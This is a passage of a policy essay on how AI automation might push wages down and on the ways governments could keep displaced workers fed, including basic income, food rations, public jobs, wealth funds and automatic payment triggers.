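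The economist Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would become less important in production, as horses had on farms after tractors arrived. The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) quotes a longer passage in which he denies that displaced workers can always find other jobs, since displaced horses didn't. He argued that lower wages might delay workers' replacement, as smaller oat rations might have delayed that of horses.

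Tractors replaced horses slowly, and for a long time farms used both. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a 1915 tractor sales booklet said that farms would always keep some horses for light jobs. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules. Yet according to Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the number of horses in the United States fell from 25 million a century ago to fewer than 7 million today. So the fact that people now work productively alongside AI doesn't show that they always will.

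Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that rising productivity doesn't show it either. If a farm replaces eight of its ten horses with tractors and still harvests 100 tonnes, its output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 50.

Farmers also lost horses as consumers of their crops. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of US cropland grew feed for horses and mules. As the animals disappeared, farmers switched most of that land to growing food for people and feed for other livestock, but the extra supply helped push down farm prices between the world wars.

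The comparison with horses fails in one important way, because people can own the machines that replace them, claim benefits and vote. They could therefore lose their wages without losing all their income.

### Wages as machines take over more tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They assume that production needs many different tasks, and that machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. As machines take over tasks, people crowd into the remaining ones, which pushes wages down. But building more machines pushes wages up, because production still needs the tasks that only people can do.

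The table applies their equations and starting values. Output and wages both start at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Output, same number of machines | Wage, same number of machines | Wage, twice as many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 | 146 |
| 75% | 127 | 65 | 146 |
| 82% | 131 | 36 | 103 |
| 90% | 131 | 36 | 37 |
| 100% | 131 | 36 | 36 |

With the original number of machines, wages reach their lowest level when there are still 18% of tasks that only people can do. Those tasks no longer keep everyone busy, so some people have to do the same work as machines for the same pay. Since workers in the model are interchangeable, everyone's wage drops to that level. Doubling the number of machines would delay the fall but not prevent it.

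In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise slightly and then collapse if full automation takes 20 years. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three years. If AI takes over many tasks at once but some hard ones remain, wages collapse, then start growing again around year nine. Wages keep rising only in the slowest scenario, in which machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that wages can fall if automation outpaces investment, even if full automation never comes.

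After the collapse, the simulated economy grows by 18% a year and spends 56% of its output on new machines, so its firms sell more to each other than to consumers. These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show that growth doesn't logically require large numbers of well-paid consumers. The model's single household owns all the machines, so the fall in wages doesn't make it poor. A real worker who owned nothing would have to live on 36% of her old pay.

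### Wage earners as savers

Growth may still depend on workers if their savings pay for the machines. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs assume that people work and save when young, spend everything when old and leave nothing to their children, and that firms produce goods from software and physical capital.

Kotlikoff explains that when software starts to last longer, programmers can earn more by writing it, so wages, saving and output all rise at first. But old programs pile up, and new programmers have to compete with code written by people who have since retired or died. Their wages fall, so they save less, while older people spend the capital they built up in the boom. If software and physical capital contribute equally to output, a 30% rise in software and a 30% fall in physical capital reduce output by about 5% (√(1.3 ×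 0.7) ≈ 0.95).

The immediate cause of this is a lack of saving, though Kotlikoff describes it as demand destroying supply. The result therefore depends on the assumption that nobody else saves enough. But rich people leave large inheritances, companies reinvest profits, and US business investment was growing fast in 2026 while the labour share was at a record low. If owners keep reinvesting, the economy is more likely to follow Korinek and Suh's path, in which output rises and wages fall.

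### When machines compete for land and energy

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, assume that machines can replace workers perfectly. If firms can expand everything else that production needs, wages may hold steady in the long run, even as workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. If something essential, such as land, is in fixed supply, wages fall and the owners of that resource take the gains.

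Suppose 100 people work on 100 units of land, output is √(land × workers), and landowners and workers each receive half the output. Then 300 machines arrive, each doing one person's work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Pay of the 100 people | 50 | 25 |
| Income of machine owners | 0 | 75 |
| Income of landowners | 50 | 100 |

If output doubled, human pay halved, and landowners earned twice as much without doing anything, a government could tax the landowners' gain without reducing the amount of land. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed resource, such as land, can cause wages to peak after about ten years even in their slowest scenario.

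Korinek and Stiglitz expect unemployment if pay falls below the cost of living, because people who can't afford to eat properly can't work well. They also consider a future in which AI systems buy land and energy for themselves, which they admit requires "a certain suspension of disbelief". They think the human population would probably shrink because people could afford fewer children, not because they starved.

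#### Cheaper food and a poorer tenant

A household can lose access to food even as food gets cheaper, if rent and energy prices rise enough. Suppose a tenant has an income of $1,500 a month, and labour, processing and selling make up 65% of the price of food, energy 10% and land 5%. If AI halves the cost of labour, processing and selling while land and energy become 50% more expensive, food costs 25% less. If land accounts for 40% of rent, rent rises by 20%. The last column shows a neighbour with the same income and original bills, but a fixed mortgage instead of rent.

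| Per month | Both, before | Tenant, after | Neighbour, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent or mortgage | $850 | $1,020 | $850 |
| Energy | $150 | $225 | $225 |
| Transport, phone, medicine | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Left for food | $350 | $105 | $275 |
| Food this buys, at old prices | $350 | $140 | $367 |

The tenant can buy 60% less food, while the neighbour can buy 5% more. To eat as before, the tenant would need a raise of about 10.5% or a cheaper home. In general, a household on a fixed income can afford less when its other essential bills rise by more than it saves on food. Poor tenants are the most exposed because rent takes so much of their income.

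#### Electricity bills and farmland so far

Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that they would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The effect on bills is clearest in the region served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power stations to be available at times of peak demand, and the price it pays rose more than ninefold for the year starting in June 2025. Its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's cost, or 63%, to data centres. If households pay two fifths of the $9.3 billion, the average household's bill rises by about $12 a month.

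This isn't a general pattern yet. Ryan Wiser and colleagues (2025) found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. That works only while the grid has spare capacity, and PJM was running short of it.

Farmland is a smaller concern nationally. A thousand data centre sites of 1,000 acres each, all built on farmland, would take just over 0.1% of the United States' 876 million or so acres of it. Corn for ethanol already takes up roughly 30 million acres. Local effects can be much stronger. Developers in Loudoun County, Virginia, have paid over $2 million an acre, compared with a national average of less than $6,000 for cropland. A farmer who rents land near a data centre site could easily lose it.

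### Work that people could still do

Economists often reply that comparative advantage would leave some work for people. Even if AI were better at everything, firms would use limited computing power where it helped most and leave other tasks to people. Restrepo (2025, *We Won't be Missed*) agrees that wages would stay above zero, but shows that they couldn't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If AI could do any work a clerk can do for $3 an hour, the clerk could earn at most $480 for a 160-hour month, less than the average US household spends on groceries in a month.

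In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before AGI, though labour's share of income falls towards zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider this gain "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with none, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could be worse off with more. His model also leaves out materials, space and energy, which could hold back growth. Even with a comparative advantage, a displaced worker would need land to feed herself without trading.

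Some customers will want a person to do the work, whatever AI costs. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose effort is the point of the sport. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may reserve jobs such as priest or judge for people, and that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. If spending on human services came to 10% of a $33 trillion economy, it could pay $50,000 each to 66 million people, a large part of the US labour force. Nobody knows whether people would choose to spend that much on human services. Restrepo doubts that many would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were far better and always available.

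### Income from shares and pensions

Households that own shares would receive some of the profits that replaced wages. In 2022 about 58% of US families owned shares, including through retirement accounts, and the median holding among them was about $52,000. A family that withdrew 4% of that a year would receive about $173 a month, less than a third of the average grocery bill. Share prices would have to triple for the withdrawals to cover groceries, and nothing would be left for rent.

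A boom in AI profits could raise share prices, but the 42% of families who own no shares would not benefit. Young people, who have had the most trouble finding work in occupations exposed to AI, have had little time to save. Current share ownership would therefore protect many older, richer households but few of those most at risk. Schemes that give everyone a share could change this.

### Governments that no longer need workers

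Wage earners could also receive income from the state, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this protection could weaken too. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and do skilled work, which gave them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. If taxes came from AI profits and machines did the work, governments would lose those reasons. They could also use AI to monitor people and stop protests, without depending on soldiers or police who might refuse orders.

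Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. They also warn that replacing wages with state benefits would give the government more power over people just as people lose economic power over the government. In the mildest version of the argument, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. In the worst, they can't afford land and energy, and firms stop maintaining the supply chains people need. The food supply would shrink only in that worst case.

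Not all oil states follow this pattern. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has used the money to support generous public services. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship when it found oil, and most of its people stayed poor. Already having institutions that protect citizens when the money arrives seems to matter a great deal.

Retired people are also evidence against the strongest form of the argument. They do little paid work, yet about a third of US federal spending goes to Social Security and Medicare, the pension and health programmes that mainly serve them. Older Americans vote at high rates, and younger voters expect to need the same programmes. However, most retired people earned their benefits through past work, and a graduate who never found a job couldn't say the same.

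Better evidence on voting comes from Brazil, where electronic voting machines in the 1990s made it much easier for people who read poorly to cast valid votes. Thomas Fujiwara (2015) found that state governments then spent more on health care, and that less educated mothers had fewer underweight babies. These people gained better care without becoming more useful to employers. But Brazil's economy still depended on their work, so the study can't show whether votes would be enough to secure such care if it didn't.

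*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Thompson and colleagues point out that computer chips have been improving more slowly than they used to, which could delay full automation. A delay would give voters more time to secure benefits by law while employers and governments still needed their work.

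## Ways to keep people fed when wages fail

A government can replace lost wages with money, food, jobs or a share of profits. The table compares seven ways to do this in the United States. The first five rows cover ten million people who each earned $65,000 and lost their jobs, and the last two cover the whole population. The costs are rough estimates and assume everyone in each group receives the payment.

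| Instrument | Who gets it | First payment | Cost per year | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, half of pay for 52 weeks | People with recent earnings | Two to three weeks in normal times | $325 billion | Overloaded computer systems, time limits |
| Wage insurance, half the loss for people who now earn $45,000 | People who find worse-paid work | After the new job starts | $100 billion | A lack of jobs |
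| Food vouchers, $298 a month | People on low incomes | Seven to 30 days | $36 billion | Budget disputes, work requirements |
| Food worth the same | Ration card holders | Next monthly ration, if the system exists | Over $36 billion | Transport failures, empty stores |
| Public jobs at $25 an hour | People able to work | About two months in 1933 | $520 billion in wages | A lack of useful projects |
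| Basic income, $298 a month | Everyone | Next payday, once it is running | $1.2 trillion | Repeal, or taxes that voters reject |
| Investment fund paying the same | Everyone | Years | $31 trillion of assets | Falling share prices, political raids |

Employers' payroll taxes fund regular unemployment insurance, so its revenue falls when payrolls shrink. General taxes or borrowing pay for most other forms of support. The AI company Anthropic (2026) considers borrowing suitable for a temporary slump. For lasting displacement, its policy framework lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use. Anthropic has a direct interest in which of these taxes governments choose.

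### Longer unemployment insurance and help with lower pay

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* supports unemployment insurance mainly because it already runs in every state. A basic income would need a new system and new decisions about eligibility. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to set federal minimum benefits, cover more kinds of workers and provide 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

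Anthropic cites research on the 2007–2009 recession and the pandemic in which extending benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to slow their search for work, which is a common objection to longer benefits. States can also check on jobseekers and help them find work. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) reports a trial that randomly selected some of 23,549 claimants for such a programme. Those selected earned more and returned to work faster, and each dollar spent saved the state $2.64. But employers were hiring heavily during the trial, in 2022 and 2023. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) found that job-search help in France benefited young graduates partly at the expense of other jobseekers, especially where work was scarce.

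A bigger problem is that unemployment insurance is meant to support people between jobs. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that it wasn't designed for lasting changes in which jobs exist. Anthropic suggests monthly "basic needs relief" for people who have used up their benefits and for new entrants, including graduates with no earnings record, who have searched for some time without finding work.

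With wage insurance, someone whose pay drops from $65,000 to $45,000 after losing a job might get half the difference, $10,000 a year, for a limited time. The US tried this for older workers who lost jobs to imports, through its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared workers on either side of the minimum age of 50. Those who qualified returned to work sooner, and the government recovered the cost through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue. Anthropic notes that Canadian and German studies were less encouraging.

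Equitable Growth (2026) describes Trade Adjustment Assistance as the longest-running US effort to help displaced workers, but Congress let it lapse, and it has accepted no new groups of workers since July 2022. To qualify, workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. A similar program for AI would require proof that AI caused a particular layoff, which even economists with payroll records struggle to establish. Covering all job losses, whatever the cause, would cost more but avoid the need for this proof.

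### What a basic income would cost

The table shows the cost of paying all of the about 343 million Americans, before counting any extra tax. The first payment matches average grocery spending per person, and the second matches the maximum SNAP benefit for someone living alone in the year to September 2026. The third gives each adult about $16,000 a year, the poverty line for one person, and adds about $5,600 for each child.

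| Monthly payment | Gross cost per year | Share of a $33 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| $216 each | $0.9 trillion | 2.7% |
| $298 each | $1.2 trillion | 3.7% |
| $1,333 per adult, $467 per child | $4.7 trillion | 14% |

Federal taxes raise about 17% of output, and paying everyone a poverty-line income would use most of that revenue. Supporters argue that the gross cost exaggerates the burden. Suppose one person earns $100,000 and another earns nothing. If both receive $16,000 and the first pays $32,000 more in tax, the gross cost is $32,000, but only $16,000 moves from the first person to the second. This argument is weaker when wages shrink, because the government then has to collect more of the tax from profits and wealth.

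Paying $16,000 only to ten million displaced workers would cost $160 billion, about a thirtieth as much as a universal payment. But officials would have to decide who qualifies, and some people would fail to apply or lose benefits over paperwork. A universal payment would reach freelancers and graduates without requiring them to apply.

### What people did with cash in Texas, Illinois and Kenya

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studies one of the largest US cash trials. Two charities gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900 before the trial.

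Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their rate of participation in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by 28 cents, so its total income rose by 72 cents. The trial offers little support for Scott Santens' optimism about what people would do with a secure income. Recipients did not get better jobs, and the researchers found no significant effect on qualifications or new businesses, though younger people may have studied more.

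Several smaller US programmes, including one that paid new mothers $333 a month, had no clear effect on employment. The trial paid more and ran while pay for low-wage work was rising quickly. If AI made jobs scarce, one person's decision to work less might open a job for someone else. A drop in working hours would do more harm if the economy still needed everyone's labour.

In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays basic incomes by mobile phone. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in 295 villages. GiveDirectly promised adults in 44 villages $0.75 a day for 12 years, and adults in 80 others received the same amount for two years. In another 71 villages each adult got about $500 at once, and the remaining 100 villages received nothing.

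During Kenya's 2020 lockdown, 68% of people in villages that received no cash payments reported going hungry in the past month. The figure was 4.9 to 10.8 points lower in villages that had received payments, with the largest reduction where payments were continuing. Even with the payments, most people reported hunger. The lockdown coincided with the season when food normally runs short, so the payments had to offset both.

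By late 2019, before the pandemic, the long-term payments had raised spending on food and increased protein consumption by roughly 15% to 25%, according to *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023). People moved from wage work into running small businesses, but total working hours didn't fall. The lump sums helped businesses at least as much, perhaps because people could buy stock or equipment straight away. Monthly payments suit a displaced worker better if she has to buy food every week and can't count on other income.

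The timing of cash can matter a great deal. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) studied one-off payments of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor Kenyan households. Infant deaths fell by 48%, but the effect faded quickly when the money arrived more than three months from a birth. Mothers ate better and gave birth in hospital more often. They also worked 53% less around the birth, which was probably part of the benefit.

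Donors outside the villages paid for all the cash in the Kenyan trials, so the results show what people do with a basic income but not how they would respond to the taxes a country would need to fund one.

### When to give cash and when to give food

Cash works well if shops have food and can restock. The Kenyan villages had an average of about three markets within 5 km, and a neighbouring study found that cash worth 18% of local output raised prices by only 0.1% to 0.2%. But J-PAL's *Preparing for shocks through Universal Basic Income* warns that if deliveries fail, a basic income may be ineffective without food rations.

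Food aid costs more to deliver than cash. In a trial in northern Ecuador, Melissa Hidrobo and colleagues (2014) compared cash, vouchers and food, each worth $40 a month. Each food delivery cost about $11, and each cash payment about $3. An agency with $51 per family could therefore provide $40 of food or $48 of cash. The cash would buy more than the $40 of food unless prices rose by over 20%. All three kinds of aid improved diets. Food increased calorie intake the most, and vouchers increased dietary variety the most.

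In remote places, giving people food has another advantage over giving them cash, because it adds to the local supply. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran (2019) studied Mexican villages that received either boxes of food or cash of equal value. Prices were lower in the villages that received food, which gave shoppers an extra benefit worth 11% of the transfer but reduced local producers' income.

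India's free grain scheme is the largest food distribution programme. The grain has been free since January 2023, and the poorest households get 35 kg a month while others get 5 kg per person, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*. The scheme cost about 2.28 trillion rupees in the 2025–26 financial year, which is roughly two-thirds of 1% of India's output and a little over $30 per recipient. Migrants can use their ration cards in other states, and by March 2026 people had collected rations away from their usual shop more than two billion times.

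*Food Transfers and Child Nutrition* (Shrinivas, Baylis and Crost, 2025) followed people in eight Indian states for five years, while a 2013 law expanded food rations by different amounts in different places. Larger rations reduced stunting (children being too short for their age) and gave families more varied diets. A family that gets free grain can spend its own money on vegetables or eggs. Wage incomes also rose, so the food didn't lead people to earn less. Nutrition Insight's *World's largest food aid program cuts child malnutrition in India* reports that the law kept almost 1.8 million children from being stunted.

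In a rich country with full supermarkets, cash or a voucher card is usually better than food parcels. But the amount has to keep up with food prices, and SNAP benefits in the United States are adjusted only once a year. Where a falling currency makes imported food expensive, the government could adjust payments every month to match the price of a basic food basket, or provide grain instead of money.

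### Public jobs

Representative Greg Casar's bill would create a Work Protection Administration to give states, cities, charities and unions grants to build housing and provide childcare and elder care, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A tax on large AI companies would fund it, at a rate that rises with unemployment. Representative Ayanna Pressley's resolution would go further and guarantee a job at $25 an hour or more, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

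The US has created public jobs quickly before. The Civil Works Administration began in November 1933 and employed about four million people by January 1934. President Roosevelt closed it that spring, partly because of its cost.

A well-run public jobs scheme can also help people it doesn't employ. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, introduced in randomly chosen areas, that paid workers in a rural jobs programme more reliably. Participating households' earnings rose by 14%, and most of the gain came from other work, because private employers had to compete for labourers. That effect would be weaker if employers could use AI instead of labourers. Public jobs also can't feed people who are ill or caring for someone full-time, so a cash benefit is needed too.

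### Owning part of the profits

If income shifts from workers to owners, people could receive it by becoming owners. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports the idea, arguing that wealth will otherwise go mostly to people who "own the robots".

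Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. Vivalt and colleagues put the 2019 payment at $1,606, or $134 a month. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend didn't reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. The fund holds more than $100,000 for each resident, but it also pays for much of the state government. A $1 trillion national fund that paid out 4% a year would give each American about $117, enough for a week or two of groceries.

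Individual accounts would also take a long time to help. A July 2025 law gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year, that would grow to about $2,400 after 18 years. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, but acknowledges that they wouldn't cushion job losses in the near term.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, objects that OpenAI's plans would entangle business and government. A government that relied on AI dividends could indeed become reluctant to regulate the companies paying them. A fund with small stakes in many industries would reduce that risk and lose less if AI companies' share prices crashed.

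### Payments that start without a vote

OpenAI and Anthropic both propose support that expands automatically when disruption passes set thresholds. How well this works depends on the rule that triggers it. The table compares three rules, assuming unemployment starts at 4.2%.

| Payments start when | Unemployment jumps to 9% and stays there | Unemployment rises 0.4 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is at least 6.5% and 10% higher than one or two years before | Start quickly, stop after about two years | Start after about six years, stop after about 11 |
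| The rate reaches 8.5% | Start quickly, continue | Start after about 11 years |
| The rate is half a point above its low of the past year | Start within months | Never start |

States can use the first rule for the existing Extended Benefits programme, which adds weeks of unemployment insurance. The extra weeks can end while unemployment is still high, because the rule requires a recent increase. Wyden's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would change the programme's triggers and have the federal government pay the full cost of the extensions. The third rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed for sending out cash early in a recession, could fail to trigger any payments if job losses build slowly.

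All three rules also miss graduates who settle for café work or stop looking. Anthropic suggests also watching wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour market. Some support needs no national threshold. Basic needs relief could begin whenever a person's unemployment benefit ends, which would protect people who lose their jobs in a boom as well as in a slump.

### What has become law

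Many of the bills in Congress on AI job loss focus on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the AI industry pay for training and a stronger safety net, as supporters describe it in his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* calls the bills first steps and recommends policies that governments can scale up as the effects of AI become clearer. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

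States have enacted few measures to address AI job loss. Utah funded grants for AI career education in 2024, and Ohio created a grant for AI training at community colleges in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* reports that a New Jersey bill would require 90 days' notice when AI displaces more than 25 workers. That would give a household with six weeks of savings much more time to prepare. But the training grants would not buy food for a displaced adult, and the largest recent change to US food aid was the 2025 law that cut SNAP.

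### Who controls the payments

People who live on transfers depend on whoever can stop the payments. An official may withhold money to win a political dispute, and a computer may reject a valid claim. When the Indian state of Jharkhand required biometric identity checks for rations, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that some eligible people who hadn't linked their identity number to their ration card lost their grain. Even Alaska's dividend isn't guaranteed. The governor cut it by about half in 2016, and the state's highest court ruled that lawmakers could decide the amount each year.

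Workers also depend on an employer who can end their wages, but they can look for another employer, while benefit recipients usually have only one government to rely on. Clear legal rights, quick appeals and more than one source of support would reduce recipients' dependence on that government. A universal payment gives officials fewer reasons to exclude anyone, but a single failure in the payment system would affect everyone at once.

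A reserve could cover interrupted payments. SNAP pays about 36 million people an average of $190 a month, so a one-month reserve would need about $6.8 billion, or 0.02% of US output. The law would also have to require the reserve's release on a fixed date. When SNAP benefits lapsed during the November 2025 government shutdown, the program had a contingency fund of around $5 billion, but the administration refused to use it until courts intervened. Social Security pensions kept arriving during the shutdown because they don't depend on a yearly spending vote, and Congress could give SNAP the same protection.

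A country also needs food in storage in case deliveries fail too. India's rules require public stocks of at least 21 million tonnes of rice and wheat, enough for nearly five months of rations.
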